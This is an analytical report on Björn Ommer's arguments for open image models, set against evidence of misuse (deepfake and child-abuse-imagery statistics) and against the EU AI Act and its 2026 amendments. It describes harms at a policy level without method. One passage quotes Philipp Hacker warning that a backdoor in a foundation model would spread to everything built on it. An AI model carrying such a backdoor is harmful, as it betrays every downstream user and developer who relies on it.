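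It is also hard to reconcile with his case for open models, since a clinic can't run or fine-tune a model without its weights. In the 2023 article, LMU noted that large companies cited pornography and fake news to justify their secrecy. Ommer objected that this logic, taken further, would leave the research to "a small handful of tech companies". A year later he gave misuse as his own reason for holding back a model. He has continued to argue for openness, and in April 2026 MCML presented running models on consumer hardware as a way for users to keep their privacy and control.

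Publishing the code but withholding the weights would reduce misuse only by giving up most of what Ommer means by democratizing AI. Other researchers could study the method, but few people have the 150,000 hours of data-centre GPU time needed to train their own model. Withholding the weights would therefore stop Herzog's teenager, but also the clinics, start-ups and home users Ommer wants to help. It would hardly hinder a foreign state that spares no expense.

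Developers can also release weights in stages, as Stability AI did in 2022 when it gave researchers access first. A clinic could apply for access in the same way, but the restriction works only until somebody shares a copy.

Ommer's 2023 argument about timing is more convincing than his 2024 account, but it is limited because a developer can't recall weights once the technology around them improves. More than two years after the first release, version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion still had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

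### Evidence on the misuse of open image models

That study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most direct evidence on what people do with open image models. The researchers examined the names, descriptions, tags and download counts of fine-tuned models that users had uploaded to two sharing platforms. For ethical reasons, they generated no images. On one platform, Civitai, they found 34,439 models tagged as depicting celebrities, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

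Hawkins and colleagues then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on both platforms. They found that 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were made to depict identifiable people. Women were the targets of 96% of these deepfake models. Most variants of both models had some other purpose, which supports Ommer's view that openness is useful, but deepfakes were much more common among variants of Flux, the better model. Ommer had considered the images too poor to deceive anyone in 2022, but poor image quality was no longer a safeguard.

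The figures count models and downloads, so the numbers of images and victims are unknown. Uploaders chose the tags, some models may appear on both platforms, and privately shared models are missing. The researchers did not examine closed models for comparison, although they note that output filters often make such images harder to produce with those models. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image generators. However, the counts come from public data, and Madeira and Albrecht found no reliable figures on the overall use of deepfakes that could replace them.

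The study partly supports Ommer's preference for acting on platforms. Hugging Face, which prohibits content published without the consent of the people shown, had 11 Stable Diffusion deepfake models, while Civitai, with looser rules, had 799. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, so banning a few users could remove many of them. Neither stricter rules nor bans would affect copies that others have already downloaded.

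The Internet Watch Foundation is a British non-profit whose analysts assess child sexual abuse imagery and have it removed from the internet. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts put 65% of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls were the victims in 97% of the illegal AI images.

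The two-year total in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have moved from pictures to video. The foundation says new open video models may have contributed to the rise in video, but this is its analysts' impression, and it keeps no record of the models used. Its counts also depend on what the public reports and where analysts search. AI material is still a small share of what they find, but they may miss some because they can often recognise an image as synthetic only when they know the child and know that the scene never happened.

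The magnifying glass comparison fits these findings in one respect, since people made sexual fakes of women and abuse imagery of children long before generative AI. But a magnifying glass only enlarges what is already there, and offenders now train models on old photographs of known victims to produce new abuse scenes. A child whose abuse ended years ago can therefore appear in any number of new images. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims.

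Ommer's advice to trust sources instead of pictures doesn't help these victims. It protects an audience from believing something false, but a sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. His other remedies, criminal penalties and faster removal, suit this kind of harm much better. British lawmakers have gone further than he did on criminal penalties. A bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, would make it a crime to create, possess or supply a model designed to generate child sexual abuse imagery, so police could act before an image appears.

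## What Ommer says about the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI according to risk, banning a few practices and setting strict rules for "high-risk" uses in areas such as medicine, education and lending, and much lighter ones for everything else. A separate chapter covers "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for foundation models.

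Ommer discussed the EU AI Act on 25 January 2024, a few days after the near-final text had leaked. He spoke at an online briefing by the Science Media Center, a German non-profit that puts journalists in touch with researchers. He was a late replacement for another speaker and appeared alongside Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). The transcript, Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), is in German.

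### Judging uses instead of the technology

Ommer was glad that the negotiators had stopped classifying algorithms as good or evil and had turned to how people apply them. He called generative AI an enabling technology, meaning one that people develop so that others can build on it. In response to comparisons with the atomic bomb, he said that a bomb is relatively easy to regulate because its only purpose is to destroy, whereas generative AI has millions of uses, and a ban would remove the wanted ones along with the others. He thought that the law should first define which results are unacceptable, and that the technology used to produce them is often secondary.

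This is also why he disliked judging models by size. In the leaked text, as he described it, any foundation model above a certain size counted as critical, whatever people did with it. The final rule is more flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it has to adjust the threshold as technology changes. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk.

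Stable Diffusion illustrates Ommer's concern. It was trained for 150,000 chip-hours on chips that can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to no more than 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about a sixtieth of the Act's threshold. Users have nevertheless adapted it to make sexual deepfakes. But lawmakers designed the threshold to catch systemic risks rather than deepfakes like these. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. For that purpose, training compute is a crude first filter that a regulator can apply before anyone has studied the model.

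### Who is responsible

Until now, Ommer said, legal responsibility had fallen on the person who broke the law. The Act shifts some of it to those who make the wrongdoing possible, and he found it hard to draw the line for a technology as versatile as AI. As an example of unclear liability, he described a firm that buys another firm's product without knowing which foundation model it contains or what risks the model brings.

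Hacker explained more precisely that the Act sets out who has to do what, while the EU's product liability directive and national law determine who pays for damage. The Act adds duties for developers, but people who misuse AI privately remain subject to ordinary law, so an insult written with AI's help still counts as an insult.

Hacker shared Ommer's preference for rules about outcomes and wanted lawmakers to rely on them more. He also explained why lawmakers had regulated the development process. AI is complex, so people may not understand how a harmful result came about, and developers know far more about a model than their customers do. Hacker described a company that uses a model to rank job applicants. If the model discriminates, the company can be liable under German equal treatment law even if it is not at fault. The company can do little to fix the model, whereas the developer can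 choose more balanced training data.

This is a good reply to Ommer, because the company that ends up responsible may well be one of the small firms he wants to protect. Ommer expected the market to help, since a supplier whose model gets its customers into legal trouble will soon lose them. He added that the pharmaceutical industry makes plenty of money even though regulators can look into every pill. The comparison supports his call for transparency, but it is hard to reconcile with his doubts about regulating toolmakers, because drug regulators examine a product before anyone has misused it.

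### Lawyers, developers and the moat

Ommer's main economic worry was that small firms would not be able to afford compliance. Large companies already have legal departments, and for them the Act is "another box on their list" (in translation). He said start-ups might end up needing more lawyers than developers, but admitted that this was polemical and said he hoped it would not happen. The law could then become a "moat" protecting the firms that can afford to comply.

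The worry follows from his case for open models. If legal advice costs a small firm as much as it saves by not training its own model, only large companies can sell products based on open models, and everyone else again depends on those companies. Asked about Stable Diffusion, Ommer said his group had wanted to democratise the technology so that smaller firms could use it too, and that the Act brought these firms new legal risks.

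Ommer also criticized the EU AI Act's vague wording. He wanted rules that made clear to everyone what is allowed, and feared the Act would leave so many grey areas that the courts would have to decide. He welcomed the special treatment of small and medium-sized firms but complained that it was unclear how it would work. He also expected that whoever first proposed a plausible reading of an unclear rule would have the best chance of getting others to adopt it, which likely favors firms with good lawyers.

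Hacker heard the same complaints from start-ups in Berlin. He thought some uncertainty was unavoidable in a law that has to fit future technology, and he hoped for technical standards with concrete measurements and official examples of what is permitted. He disagreed about who would suffer most. He said start-ups that develop advanced foundation models spend so much on training that compliance is typically no problem for them, but compliance is a considerable hurdle for smaller firms in high-risk fields. However, he criticised a provision in the leaked text that gave models already on the market 24 months to comply and new ones only 12, which favoured established providers.

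Ommer saw little difficulty for LMU because the text exempted research at universities and in companies. He added that banning research on models above a certain size would have conflicted with the German constitution's guarantee of academic freedom. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes an exclusion for models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". That wording protects a laboratory's experiments more clearly than its release of finished weights, and Ommer's group has also released weights.

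Companies that adapt an open model have less to fear from the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models than Ommer suggested. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a company that modifies such a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion, if it counts as a general-purpose model, the threshold would be 50,000 hours on a data-centre chip, or about 100,000 euros at Fraunhofer's price of 2 euros an hour. Few firms spend that much on fine-tuning. Companies that adapt a model must still follow the rules for the product they sell, which are strict for clinical diagnostic software.

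### When a powerful model is open

The developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training content

Open models are exempt from the first two. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use, and releases it under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. Stable Diffusion's original licence prohibits certain harmful uses, so it might not qualify.

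The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. Ommer had pointed to this conflict in 2024. The leaked text favoured open source because it creates transparency, but withdrew the privilege where safety was at stake. He asked, without answering, what should happen to very powerful open-source models that people could put to critical uses.

Under the final Act, a developer may still publish an open model that poses systemic risks, but must meet the same obligations as the developer of a closed one, including assessing and reducing those risks. Under Recital 104, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt the developer from these obligations.

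If an open model above the threshold gave competent help with making a chemical weapon, a law that punishes outcomes would apply only after an attack, and the attacker might not care about punishment. The developer can test the model beforehand, remove dangerous training data or decide not to publish it. Hacker's defence of minimum duties is therefore stronger here than Ommer's general principle. Hacker called the rules for foundation models narrow and fairly proportionate, and wanted regulators to concentrate on a few dangers such as biological and chemical terrorism and weak cybersecurity. He warned that a backdoor in a foundation model would spread to everything built on it. The comparison with the bomb is less reassuring here, because a model can have millions of harmless uses and one catastrophic one.

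The duties are also harder to fulfil for an open model, because its developer cannot block requests or suspend accounts once people have downloaded it. A careful developer might therefore keep the most capable models closed. This would affect Ommer's plans only indirectly, since most compact models stay below the threshold, but anyone hoping for an open alternative to the best models would be worse off.

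### The rules in late 2026

The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Ommer and Hacker had both warned in 2024 that much would depend on how the EU filled in the details, and Hacker had wanted the standards and guidelines in place on time.

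| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Marking of synthetic content, new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

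Small firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may now submit simplified technical documentation, and regulators' expectations for their quality management depend on their size. This partly answers Ommer's complaint that the help for small firms was undefined. The postponement gives them time, but a start-up developing medical software today still has to plan for requirements whose standards are unfinished.

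Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The article also requires professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Ommer told the Ethics Council in June 2024 that such rules work only with people who cooperate. The Act does little to change that. Someone running an open model at home can often remove the step that adds the mark, and private users fall outside the Act's duties, as Hacker had pointed out.

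The new ban is closer to what Ommer wanted in one way, because it depends on what a system produces and applies to models of any size. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Nobody may market a system intended to produce such material, or use a system to produce it. But toolmakers without that intention are also liable if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and they have not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

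It is unclear whether the fine-tuning behind many deepfake models counts as a "significant" modification. If it does, the person who publishes the adapted version is probably responsible for it, rather than the developer of the original open model. The European Union takes open-source releases into account when judging which corrective measures are reasonable. Regulators and courts will have to work out the rest, and Ommer has complained about this kind of grey area.

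Germany named its authorities almost a year after the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the early end of the previous federal government. The implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications. The agency offers small firms an online tool for estimating how risky their system is, and is setting up a "sandbox" where they can test products under supervision (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the law for giving companies more legal certainty. Companies now know which authority to ask, although the European Commission still supervises general-purpose models.

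The Act's meaning is less settled. At another Science Media Center briefing, held before the German law passed, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, called the definition of an "AI system" completely unclear and said that the Commission's guidelines had made it worse. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, had helped to write 20 to 30 pages of legal commentary on the few lines of that definition. He said that some companies were giving up on AI out of fear, but he advised them to go ahead because the prohibitions were manageable. Wendehorst, too, thought that the Act did not deserve its reputation as a monster, and that it was too early to judge how it worked in practice. Ommer was right about the vagueness, but whether it has built a moat is still unknown. The high-risk rules, which Hacker expected to burden small firms most, do not apply yet.

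No later comment by Ommer on the Act has turned up. He had asked for clearer rules, and at the 2024 briefing he did not call for a suspension. His state government has gone much further. On 8 October 2025, it announced that the Bavarian cabinet had decided to seek a temporary suspension of the EU's AI rules (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung*, 2025). The following year, the state's digital minister described the Bavarian AI Council, which Ommer co-chairs, as one of the "strong partners" (in translation) for this demand (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026).
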